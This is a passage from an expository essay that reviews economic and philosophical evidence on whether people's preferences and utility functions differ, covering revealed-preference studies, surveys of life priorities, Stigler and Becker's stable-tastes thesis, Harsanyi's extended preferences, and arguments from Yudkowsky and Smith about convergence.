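Some of these differences may be noise. We tend to find more contradictions as we see more choices, even when one person made all the choices. To measure this effect, Castillo and Freer used another experiment, in which 93 students and staff at Berkeley made 50 choices each. They measured how much waste increased between random sets of 25 choices and the same person's full 50. They set a tolerance that covered 95 per cent of these increases, and counted two Dutch participants as different only if combining their choices increased waste by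 more than this tolerance.

With this tolerance, the number of types fell from 131 to 35. Two other measures of inconsistency gave 17 and 5, so the count depends heavily on the measure, though all three leave more than one type. The Berkeley participants were more consistent than the Dutch participants, so a tolerance based on them may be too low.

These types concern gambles. Like Ruth and Tomas, people of different types may still rank every sure outcome identically, so the types are weaker evidence about how people rank complete futures.

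### How far apart two people could be

Surana put limits on the Kendall distance between two people, which is the share of pairs of options that they rank in opposite orders. Unlike a count of types, this distance is smaller for two people who disagree once than for two who disagree about everything.

In Surana's illustration, two people rank four baskets, which make six pairs. From their choices, we can work out how both people rank two of the pairs. They agree about one and disagree about the other. We can't tell whether they agree about the other four, so they disagree about at least one pair and at most five, and the distance is between 0.17 (1/6) and 0.83 (5/6). Their true rankings differ on four pairs, a distance of 0.67.

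Surana applied the method to single, working Americans in a long-running household survey. The options were combinations of leisure and spending. A woman who earns $20 an hour gives up $20 of spending for each extra hour of leisure, so her wage is the price of leisure. Surana used eight observations of each person, from 1999 to 2013, and kept the 171 of 213 people whose own choices were almost perfectly consistent.

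On average, two people disagree about somewhere between 3.7 and 64 per cent of the comparisons. For at least half of all pairs, the lower limit is zero, so one ranking could account for both people's choices. But one pair must disagree about at least 65 per cent.

Two people with unrelated rankings would disagree about half the time, which is within the average limits. Eight choices per person are therefore too few to tell whether most of these people have nearly the same preferences or almost nothing in common. The choices do rule out a single ranking for everyone. If people can share a type only when the lower limit between them is zero, the sample needs 29 types.

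Surana prefers a small number of types because it makes the model simpler, but accepts that each person might have a unique type. When Surana used the 29 types to estimate how people's cost of living changed between 2007 and 2011, the estimates were on average 45 per cent more precise than those based on 29 age groups. The types also gave narrower predictions of people's later choices, but these predictions were wrong more often. We would expect this if some people of the same type had different preferences that their first eight choices didn't reveal.

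The survey may also make people's preferences look more different than they are. Surana's model assumes that people choose how many hours they work, but many employers set the hours. Two people who both want a four-day week will seem to disagree if only one of them has a boss who allows it.

### Pairs that fit and groups that don't

A single utility function can fit the choices of any two shoppers among Wanda, Xavier and Yara even when none fits all three. Seror (2026) uses this fact in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* to detect differences that comparing people two at a time misses.

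The method picks a month at random for each household and goes through the households in random order. Each household joins the first group whose combined purchases would still be consistent if it joined, or starts a new group if there is none. Seror repeats this hundreds of times and records how often each pair of households ends up together. This gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. The scores form a network with stronger links between more similar households.

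Seror studied what 480 American households bought across 379 food categories over 26 months. When he compared two households at a time, their purchases were consistent with the same preferences 99 per cent of the time. But when he sorted all the households into groups, two households landed in the same group only 37 per cent of the time on average. He concludes that people's preferences differ much more than comparisons between two people suggest.

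The 37 per cent figure is not the share of households with the same preferences, however. In a simulation of 100 shoppers, those with identical utility functions landed in the same group only about 56 per cent of the time, even though their choices could never conflict with each other. Because they faced different prices, one shopper's choices could conflict with those of someone already in a group while another's did not. The scores for individual pairs also change under a different sorting rule, and Seror warns against interpreting a pair's score as the distance between two people.

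In the same simulation, people with the same utility function were grouped together only 1.07 times as often as people with different ones when each shopper made one choice, but more than 500 times as often when each made 25. Even large differences in people's preferences can be almost undetectable if we observe each person only once.

### What people want more of

Purchases of milk and hours of leisure cover a small part of what people care about. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked about 126 aspects of life, from sleep and health to social status and trust in the courts. Participants in an online survey first rated how much of each aspect they had, from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes, such as four more points of one aspect or five more of another. The main analysis covers 574,282 of these choices by 896 people.

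If someone prefers four extra points of sleep to five extra points of excitement, a point of sleep must be worth at least 1.25 times as much to her as a point of excitement. By varying the numbers, Benjamin and colleagues estimated what one more point of each aspect was worth to each person (its *marginal utility*), while allowing for random errors in the answers.

People valued family, financial security and health most. Parents valued a point of their children's health about 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. A point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average, and status was near the bottom.

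Different demographic groups had very similar priorities. The only clear difference between men and women was that women placed more value on not feeling anxious. Education made no significant difference. Democrats gave more weight to the fair treatment of women, and Republicans to having their culture and traditions honoured, but their priorities were close on most aspects.

Individuals differed far more. Even for general measures such as happiness, on which people agreed unusually well, the typical spread was a factor of about two. If the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about a third of people valued a point at less than half or more than twice the typical amount.

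To estimate how much disagreement such a spread produces, suppose a point of health is typically worth twice as much as a point of free time, and people's values for each vary independently by a factor of two. About 76 per cent of people would then prefer a point of health to a point of free time, and two people picked at random would disagree 2 × 0.76 × 0.24 = 36 per cent of the time. This rate would hold within every demographic group even if the groups' averages were identical.

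The survey's choices were hypothetical, and its participants were not representative of Americans. Some may have given the answers they thought they should. Benjamin and colleagues found that aspects people might be embarrassed to want tended to have lower values, but this potential embarrassment explained only 15 per cent of the variation between aspects.

### The same utility function in different circumstances

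A larger problem for our purposes is that people can value an extra point differently even if they have the same utility function. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of older people, who may value mobility more because they have less of it. Someone short of sleep may likewise value extra sleep more.

Suppose Yusuf and Zofia both have the utility function

u = ln(sleep) + ln(social life),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With this function, an extra point of either aspect is worth about 1 divided by the number of points a person already has.

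| | Sleep | Social life | Value of one more point of sleep | Value of two more points of social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yusuf | 20 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Zofia | 80 | 20 | 0.0125 | 0.1 |

Yusuf would choose the sleep and Zofia the social life. But they would rank complete lives the same way. For example, both would rank a life with 50 points of each above the lives they have now.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest a way to tell differences in circumstances from differences in taste. If people differ only in how easily they can get something, those who have less of it should value an extra point more, as Yusuf does with sleep. If they differ only in taste, those who have more of it should value an extra point more, because they care more about it and have given up more to get it.

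For many aspects in the survey, people with lower levels placed more value on an increase, but for others the relationship was flat or reversed. In a separate survey, participants judged whether people who didn't want more of an aspect already had plenty or just didn't value it. Their judgements partly predicted which pattern each aspect would follow (correlation 0.41). Both circumstances and tastes therefore seem to affect people's trade-offs, so their orderings probably differ less than their trade-offs do.

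Many of the questions, such as those about "your children's health", are also about the respondent's own life, so people who give the same answers agree only about centred futures.

### Which illnesses are worse

In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) tested whether cultures differ in how they judge health problems. They might differ because losing a finger, for example, may matter more to a farmer than to a teacher. For a global study of disease, the researchers described two people with different health problems and asked participants which was healthier. Interviewers asked people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and others answered online.

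The results were very similar across the surveys. The estimated severity of the conditions in each survey had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the estimates from all the surveys combined, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues concluded that, contrary to the common view, such judgements do not vary widely between cultures.

This is good evidence that cultures agree on average, but individuals may still disagree. If 60 per cent of people in every country thought that deafness was worse than a bad back, the national results would be identical, yet two people chosen at random from the same country would disagree 48 per cent of the time. Being healthier is also not quite the same as being better off. A musician might accept that deaf people are healthier than people with heart disease and still rather have heart disease than be deaf.

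### A few broad dimensions

People's preferences would be easier to compare if a few underlying traits accounted for most of the differences. The economist Jonathan Chapman and colleagues measured 21 kinds of economic behaviour, including patience, generosity and aversion to risk, in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Many of the measures were correlated, so the researchers could summarise the 21 with six components.

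Seror also found that the most important dimension of difference between households in the food purchases carried about three times as much weight as the next, and that a household's position on it was related to family size. But in a separate set of choices between lotteries, a single dimension dominated only when he used one choice per person. With more choices per person, several dimensions of similar importance appeared. Finding only a few dimensions can therefore be partly a result of having little data.

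Even if six numbers captured everything about a person's preferences, everyone could have a different combination. If each number had 45 possible levels, there would be 45⁶, or about 8.3 billion, combinations, enough for every person alive. But we could find those differences only with measurements precise enough to tell neighbouring levels apart, and people's answers may change too much from one occasion to the next to allow that.

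### Comparing people with themselves

A person's preference ordering is effectively unique only if it differs from everyone else's by more than it varies over time. The usual measure of this variation is the *retest correlation*, the correlation between people's scores on the same test on two occasions. A correlation of 1 means that people's relative positions stay exactly the same, and 0 means that the first scores don't help predict the second.

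The psychologist Kris Kirby measured time preferences by asking people to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later, and found a retest correlation of about 0.7 after a year. How stable risk preferences appear depends more on the method. The psychologist Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking and retested 109 of the adults after six months. People's descriptions of their own attitudes to risk were fairly stable, but their behaviour in gambling tasks was much less so.

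The same person may also be more willing to take risks in some settings than in others. Liang cites a study of six kinds of financial decision in which a single attitude to risk could explain all six choices for just over 30 per cent of people.

To see what these correlations imply for uniqueness, suppose we test a woman in January and again in March. We can ask how many other people's January scores are closer to her January score than her own March score is. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread on both occasions, and the retest correlation is r, the expected share of people is

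arccos(r ÷ √(3 − 2r)) ÷ 180°.

Suppose someone takes a test in January and again in March, and the test has a retest correlation of 0.5. About 38 per cent of other people would score closer to her January score than she does in March. One test of risk or patience therefore can't single anyone out as effectively unique.

Several traits together distinguish people better than a single trait does. The next table extends the calculation to traits that vary independently, and measures the distance between two sets of scores as the sum of their squared differences.

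| Number of independent traits | Share of people closer to her than she is, with r = 0.5 | With r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 31% |
| 6 | 20% | 8% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.4% |

Even with 20 traits and a retest correlation of 0.7, about 30 million people would score closer to the woman's January scores than she did in March. We would need about 110 independent traits at that correlation, or about 300 at a correlation of 0.5, to bring the expected number of such people below one.

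Six broad economic traits fall far short of making someone effectively unique, although researchers could measure each one more reliably by asking more questions. People also have preferences about particular foods, faces, places, friends and causes. These could make someone effectively unique if enough of them are stable and don't depend on the same few traits, but no study has measured that many of one person's preferences twice.

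## Whether one utility function could lie behind everyone's choices

In the studies of purchases and surveys, researchers infer from people's choices that their preferences differ. But people with the same utility function can still choose differently if their circumstances, skills or information differ, as Yusuf and Zofia did because one of them was short of sleep. Some economists and philosophers think these differences could explain most or even all of the variety in what people do.

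Their arguments are easier to assess if we distinguish three things that people might share. People share *inputs* if they care about the same kinds of things, such as pain, company and fairness. They share *weights* if each of those things also matters as much to one person as to another. They share an *ordering* if they rank all complete futures alike. People can share inputs but not weights, as the example of pain and embarrassment showed. They can also share weights and still order futures differently, because the same event can affect them differently. Two brothers may give pleasure the same weight, but if only one of them enjoys opera, they will rank an evening at the opera differently.

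### The same tastes for everyone

When economists trace a difference in behaviour to a difference in tastes, they usually stop there and leave the tastes to psychologists. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, urged them to keep looking for an explanation. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. On this view, people behave differently because their prices or incomes differ.

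In Stigler and Becker's theory, households combine goods with time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, such as good health or the enjoyment of a concert. These things have no market price, so the relevant price is a *shadow price*, which is the money and time the household must spend to produce one more unit.

Their main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that his taste stays the same and he gets better at listening with practice. He then gets more appreciation out of each hour, so the shadow price of appreciation falls and he consumes more of it.

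Suppose Marcus and Leila each have ten free hours a week, which they divide between listening to music and walking. Both have the utility function

u = √(music appreciation) + √(hours of walking),

where appreciation equals hours of listening multiplied by skill. Marcus has never studied music and has a skill of 1. Leila learned the cello as a child and has a skill of 4. Each then chooses the hours that give the highest utility.

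| | Marcus | Leila |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 4 |
| Time needed for one unit of appreciation | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Hours of music | 5 | 8 |
| Hours of walking | 5 | 2 |
| Music appreciation | 5 | 32 |

Marcus would divide his time exactly as Leila does if he had her skill. An observer who saw only the hours each spends on music would wrongly conclude that Leila cares more about it.

Skill doesn't always increase the time people spend on something. With a different utility function, Leila might get all the music she wanted in three hours and spend the other seven walking. Stigler and Becker expect listening time to rise with skill only if people want much more appreciation when its price falls. In their explanation of heroin addiction, the shadow price of euphoria rises because taking heroin makes later euphoria harder to produce. If a user's demand for euphoria barely responds to its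 price, he takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria, without any change in his tastes.

Stigler and Becker explain custom in a similar way, which bears on the LessWrong commenter's appeal to acculturation. They regard customs as knowledge and skills that people have built up to cope with their surroundings. When those surroundings change permanently, young people usually adapt more than old people. Stigler and Becker's explanation is that old people have fewer years left in which to benefit from new skills, whereas the common explanation is that the young are less attached to tradition. If a grandmother and her grandson emigrate and only he learns the new language, they may still want the same things.

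If this account were true of everything people do, everyone would have the same weights. They would also order centred futures the same way, provided that the descriptions of those futures included skills and that people who swapped places also swapped skills. Marcus and Leila, for example, would both rather have her skill and eight hours of music than his skill and five hours.

### A fact or a method

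It is unclear whether Stigler and Becker think people's tastes really are the same. They call their thesis "an assertion about the world" and suggest that tastes do not "differ importantly between people". But they also hold that nobody can prove the thesis directly, and that economists should choose between the two views of tastes according to which gives more useful results. By the end of the paper, they have recast the hypothesis as advice to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

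So they are mainly proposing a method, and a method can be useful even if its assumption is false. An economist who always looks for a hidden price before accepting a difference in taste may find many hidden prices, even if some people simply dislike music. The claim that tastes don't differ *importantly*, even read as a statement of fact, allows small differences, and a small difference is enough to make an ordering strictly unique.

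A common objection is that unobserved skill can explain anything. If Marcus took cello lessons and still listened for only five hours a week, we could say that he lacked some other skill. In *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of economic theories of preference change, Jacobs (2016) observes that we can always explain a change in behaviour by adding another factor to the utility function, and that we can assume a hidden factor if we find no visible one. The survey's main example of a hidden factor is the skill in Stigler and Becker's theory. Jacobs concludes that whether a person's preferences are stable is, strictly speaking, a matter of definition. The same reasoning applies to whether two people's preferences are the same.

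Stigler and Becker make the same charge against their opponents. They call differences in taste "a convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis is stuck, and claim that assuming such differences has never explained any significant behaviour. According to Jacobs, Becker and the economist Robert Michael had argued earlier that a model that lets tastes change, without a theory of how they change, can explain any observation.

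Both charges are fair when someone makes up the skill or taste after seeing the behaviour, but not if we can measure skill or taste separately. For example, we could give cello lessons to randomly chosen people and check whether they then listened to more music than those who weren't chosen. The claim that differences in taste explain nothing also looks too strong today. Surana got more precise estimates of changes in the cost of living by grouping people by their preferences than by grouping them by age.

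### One utility function and many prices

Misjudged prices could also make people with the same preferences buy different things. Quah and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Price Heterogeneity as a source of Heterogenous Demand*, consider a researcher who knows the average price of each good on several occasions and how much each person spent on it. Shoppers may act on prices that differ from the average because they shop in different places or misjudge what things cost. A shopper who misjudges prices decides how much to spend on each good, sticks to that plan, and ends up with more or less than she expected.

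Suppose each person perceives the price of a good as a fixed multiple of its average price. Someone who overestimates the price of milk by 10 per cent today will also overestimate it by 10 per cent next month. Quah and Tserenjigmid prove that one common utility function, combined with these personal multiples, fits the spending data if and only if a separate utility function for each person does. If everyone buys a particular good on every occasion, the result holds even when people misjudge only that good's price.

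We can try this on Uma and Viktor, whose choices of fruit seemed to rule out a shared utility function. Uma paid $1 for an apple and $2 for a pear, and bought 2 apples and 5 pears. Viktor paid $2 for an apple and $1 for a pear, and spent $10 on apples and $2 on pears. Suppose Viktor believes that all fruit costs half its actual price. He then expects to get 10 apples and 4 pears, although he will get only 5 and 2. Uma couldn't have afforded 10 apples and 4 pears, which would have cost her $18, so her choice doesn't show that she prefers her own basket. A single utility function can therefore fit both choices, ranking the basket Viktor expected above the one Uma bought.

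The general proof has two steps:

1. A constant multiple never creates or removes a conflict among one person's own choices. Someone who thinks apples cost twice their actual price expects half as many for her money. When we work out what that basket would have cost her on another occasion, the doubled price cancels the halved quantity, so the basket costs the same as it would have without the error.
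2. We can line people up and give each of them a much lower multiple than the person before. Each person then expects a basket so large that nobody earlier in the line could have afforded it. Choices can reveal that someone prefers her own basket to that of a person earlier in the line, but never to that of a person later in the line. No circle of preferences can therefore connect different people, and by Afriat's theorem a single utility function fits them all.

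The theorem has content only if the multiples are constant. If people's errors can vary from one occasion to the next and only have to average out, one utility function fits almost any spending data, even data from people who contradict themselves. The only condition is that everyone always buys some of the same two goods.

We therefore can't tell from spending data alone whether people have different preferences or misjudge prices in different ways, just as we couldn't separate Mr Smith's beliefs from his utilities by looking at his bets. This doesn't make a shared utility function likely. Quah and Tserenjigmid leave it to the researcher to judge whether the price errors are reasonable in a given case, and the errors may have to be enormous. People whose choices don't conflict can misjudge prices by the same multiple, so we need at most one multiple for each preference type. But if each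 multiple had to be half the one before, then with the 29 types in Surana's sample, some people would have to perceive prices about 270 million times as high as others do.

Other evidence can help decide between the explanations. We could ask Viktor what he thinks apples cost, or show him the correct prices and see whether he changes his order. We could also let Uma and Viktor each choose a bag of pears or a bag of apples at no charge. If they still chose differently, prices couldn't be the reason, although Stigler and Becker might suspect that Uma is better at cooking pears. Benjamin and colleagues' survey of 126 aspects of life also involved no prices, and individuals' answers still varied a great deal, though their circumstances explain part of this.

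Complete futures have no prices, so if people behaved differently only because they misjudged prices, everyone would rank complete futures the same way.

### Preferences about being someone else

In 1977 Arrow suggested counting the ability to enjoy wine as a good, along with the wine itself. With a complete list of such goods, he wrote, everyone should have the same utility function. *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome 1993) takes Arrow to be talking about extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person, with that person's tastes, in another situation.

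Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. Each of them can compare being Makena and eating meat with being Laurence and eating fish. Makena knows she will never be Laurence, but people often have preferences about things they know won't happen. Greaves and Lederman treat these extended preferences as rankings of centred worlds, so we need no new kind of preference to make sense of them.

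Makena and Laurence could share a single extended ordering and still eat different dinners. For example, both might rank the options like this:

1. being Laurence and eating fish
2. being Makena and eating meat
3. being Laurence and eating meat
4. being Makena and eating fish.

Makena will order meat because the second option ranks above the fourth, and Laurence will order fish because the first ranks above the third. If everyone had the same extended preferences, they would share one utility function over centred futures despite their different tastes.

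Harsanyi argued that they do match. His reasoning, as Broome and Greaves and Lederman reconstruct it, goes like this:

1. People's preferences have causes, such as their genes and upbringing.
2. The laws of psychology are the same for everyone, so anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences.
3. If two people seem to have different extended preferences, some difference in the causes must explain it.
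4. We can add those causes to the description of the options. A life of adventure then comes with a taste for adventure and the upbringing that produced it, and a quiet life comes with a taste for quiet and the upbringing that produced that.
5. Nothing is now left to make people disagree, so everyone ranks the options in the same way.

On this view, the commenter's bias and acculturation would become part of what people rank, and would no longer give them different rankings.

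### Causes and objects

Broome objects that a cause of someone's preferences isn't automatically something those preferences are about. His simplest example is a person who cares more about comfort and less about excitement as she gets older. If t is her age, c her comfort and e her excitement, her preferences at each age fit the formula

U = (t/100) × ln c + (1 − t/100) × ln e.

If age alone affected how people weigh comfort against excitement, this one formula would fit everybody. But people of different ages would still have different orderings, because the formula gives a separate ordering for each age.

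The formula does not show whether she would rather be thirty or sixty. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U is higher at sixty, but dividing the whole formula by t/100 makes U higher at thirty without changing her preferences at any given age.

| | Age 30 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| U with 60 comfort and 40 excitement | 3.81 | 3.93 |
| U with 40 comfort and 60 excitement | 3.97 | 3.85 |
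| U ÷ (t/100) with 60 comfort and 40 excitement | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| U ÷ (t/100) with 40 comfort and 60 excitement | 13.2 | 6.4 |

Under both formulas, she prefers more excitement at thirty and more comfort at sixty. The formulas differ only in the comparison between the columns, so we can't learn from either one how she feels about getting older.

Harsanyi's argument has the same flaw. A woman can include upbringings among the things she ranks, but the upbringing she actually had still influences how she ranks them. Broome gives himself as an example. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and working conditions, than a financial adviser with an adviser's, because an academic has some chance of contributing to knowledge. He knows he would care less about knowledge as an adviser, but he cares about it now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference.

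Greaves and Lederman also conclude that people's extended preferences don't all coincide, at least if being rational requires little more than having consistent preferences. They use an example from Broome's *Extended preferences* (1998), in which Olga values understanding more than high earnings, and Neil the reverse. Even if each option includes both a career and the causes that lead people to value it, Olga still prefers the academic's life and Neil the banker's. More information wouldn't necessarily change this, because neither need be missing facts or reasoning badly.

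Harsanyi also accepted a weaker principle, that everyone's extended preferences agree with each person's preferences about her own life. Since Makena prefers meat, Laurence should also rank being Makena and eating meat above being Makena and eating fish. This is plausible for dinners but less so for careers. Neil might think that even someone with Olga's values would have a better life in a bank, and his preferences could still be consistent.

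Broome finds in Harsanyi and Arrow a second argument that everyone's extended preferences match. If Neil had all of Olga's characteristics, nothing of his own personality would be left, so being Olga would be exactly as good for him as it is for her. The same is true for anyone else who imagines being her. If people always preferred what would be better for them, they would all rank the two lives in the same order.

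Broome accepts everything except the assumption that people always prefer what would be better for them. He thinks that lives contain different kinds of good, and that no objective scale completely ranks amounts of one against amounts of another. Even two rational, well-informed people can then give knowledge and luxury different weights without either being wrong. Someone who thinks that only happiness makes a life good has more reason to expect agreement, because any two lives could be ranked by how much happiness they contain. This second argument therefore depends on whether there is a single measure of a good life.

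Harsanyi's remaining claim is that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. Those laws may produce different orderings from different genes and experiences, just as the formula for comfort and excitement produces different orderings from different ages.

### One morality beneath the layers

MugaSofer also thought that people share an underlying morality despite their differences, and that they apply it imperfectly, much as they make mistakes in mathematics. MugaSofer referred to two ideas from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong.

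Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* that everyone must have the same complex mental machinery. Suppose some ability needs six genes working together, and a tenth of the population has each gene. The chance that someone has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so the genes would hardly ever help anyone and natural selection would do little to preserve them. The genes have to spread one at a time, because a gene that depends on another gives little advantage until the other is nearly universal. By the time an ability depends on dozens of genes, almost everyone has it, just as all birds have wings even though some have slightly smoother feathers than others.

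Yudkowsky allows an exception for sex differences. He also points out that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

Commenters on the post thought he had overstated the case. One pointed out that a second gene that does no harm on its own can spread even when only a fifth of the population has the first, though its advantage is then a fifth as large as if everyone had the first. Another suggested that several types of personality might persist because each does well when it is rare.

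Even without these objections, the argument would support only the claim that people share some of the inputs to their preferences. Goslings all tend to follow the first large moving thing they see. A gosling that hatches beside its mother will follow her, and one that hatches beside a farmer may follow the farmer, so the same tendency can lead them to want different things. People could likewise all have the capacity for loyalty and be loyal to different groups.

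Weights can also differ between people who share the same machinery. Small genetic differences might make one person slightly more fearful than another. Tooby and Cosmides, who also defend the psychological unity of humankind, note in *On Universality and Uniqueness* that each individual is a unique combination of genes and differs from others in tens of thousands of ways. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on his post that his principle doesn't apply to human artefacts and ideas, which can change in many coordinated ways at once, so his argument gives no reason to expect acculturation to leave people with the same preferences.

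### Whether reflection would bring agreement

The other idea MugaSofer mentioned is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed.

The proposal doesn't require people to agree about everything, and MugaSofer's opponent pointed out that it doesn't show that human morality is coherent. The opponent also thought the conditions were underspecified, especially the one about growing up together. Unlike knowledge and careful reasoning, growing up further together might give people a common morality, so if they then agreed, this would be no evidence that they had one to begin with. In Schulz's simulation, families came to share a utility scale only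 because they learned from the same myth.

Philosophers disagree about whether better reasoning alone would produce agreement. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would come to have the same desires about what to do in any circumstances. Part of his evidence is that past moral arguments, such as those about slavery, have led to wide agreement. This evidence resembles MugaSofer's argument from persuasion and has the same weakness, since people who agree about slavery may still disagree about much else.

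David Sobel replied in 1999 that Smith had given no good reason to expect such convergence. If people start with different desires, each may be able to make those desires consistent without moving closer to the others. In 1989 Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible, but he left open whether everyone would then value the same things. The experiments that gave people facts or a weekend of discussion can't settle the question.

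Even Smith didn't expect everyone to have the same tastes. If one friend prefers wine and the other beer, they have reasons to go to different bars. Like Harsanyi, Smith treated tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so both friends could agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to choose the wine bar. They would then agree about what people should do given their tastes, but they could still rank an evening at the wine bar differently.

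If reflection led everyone to the same ordering, it would be an ordering of informed preferences. MugaSofer would then be right that people share a standard they apply badly. The other commenter could still be right about the preferences people have now, which ignorance, bias and upbringing have influenced.
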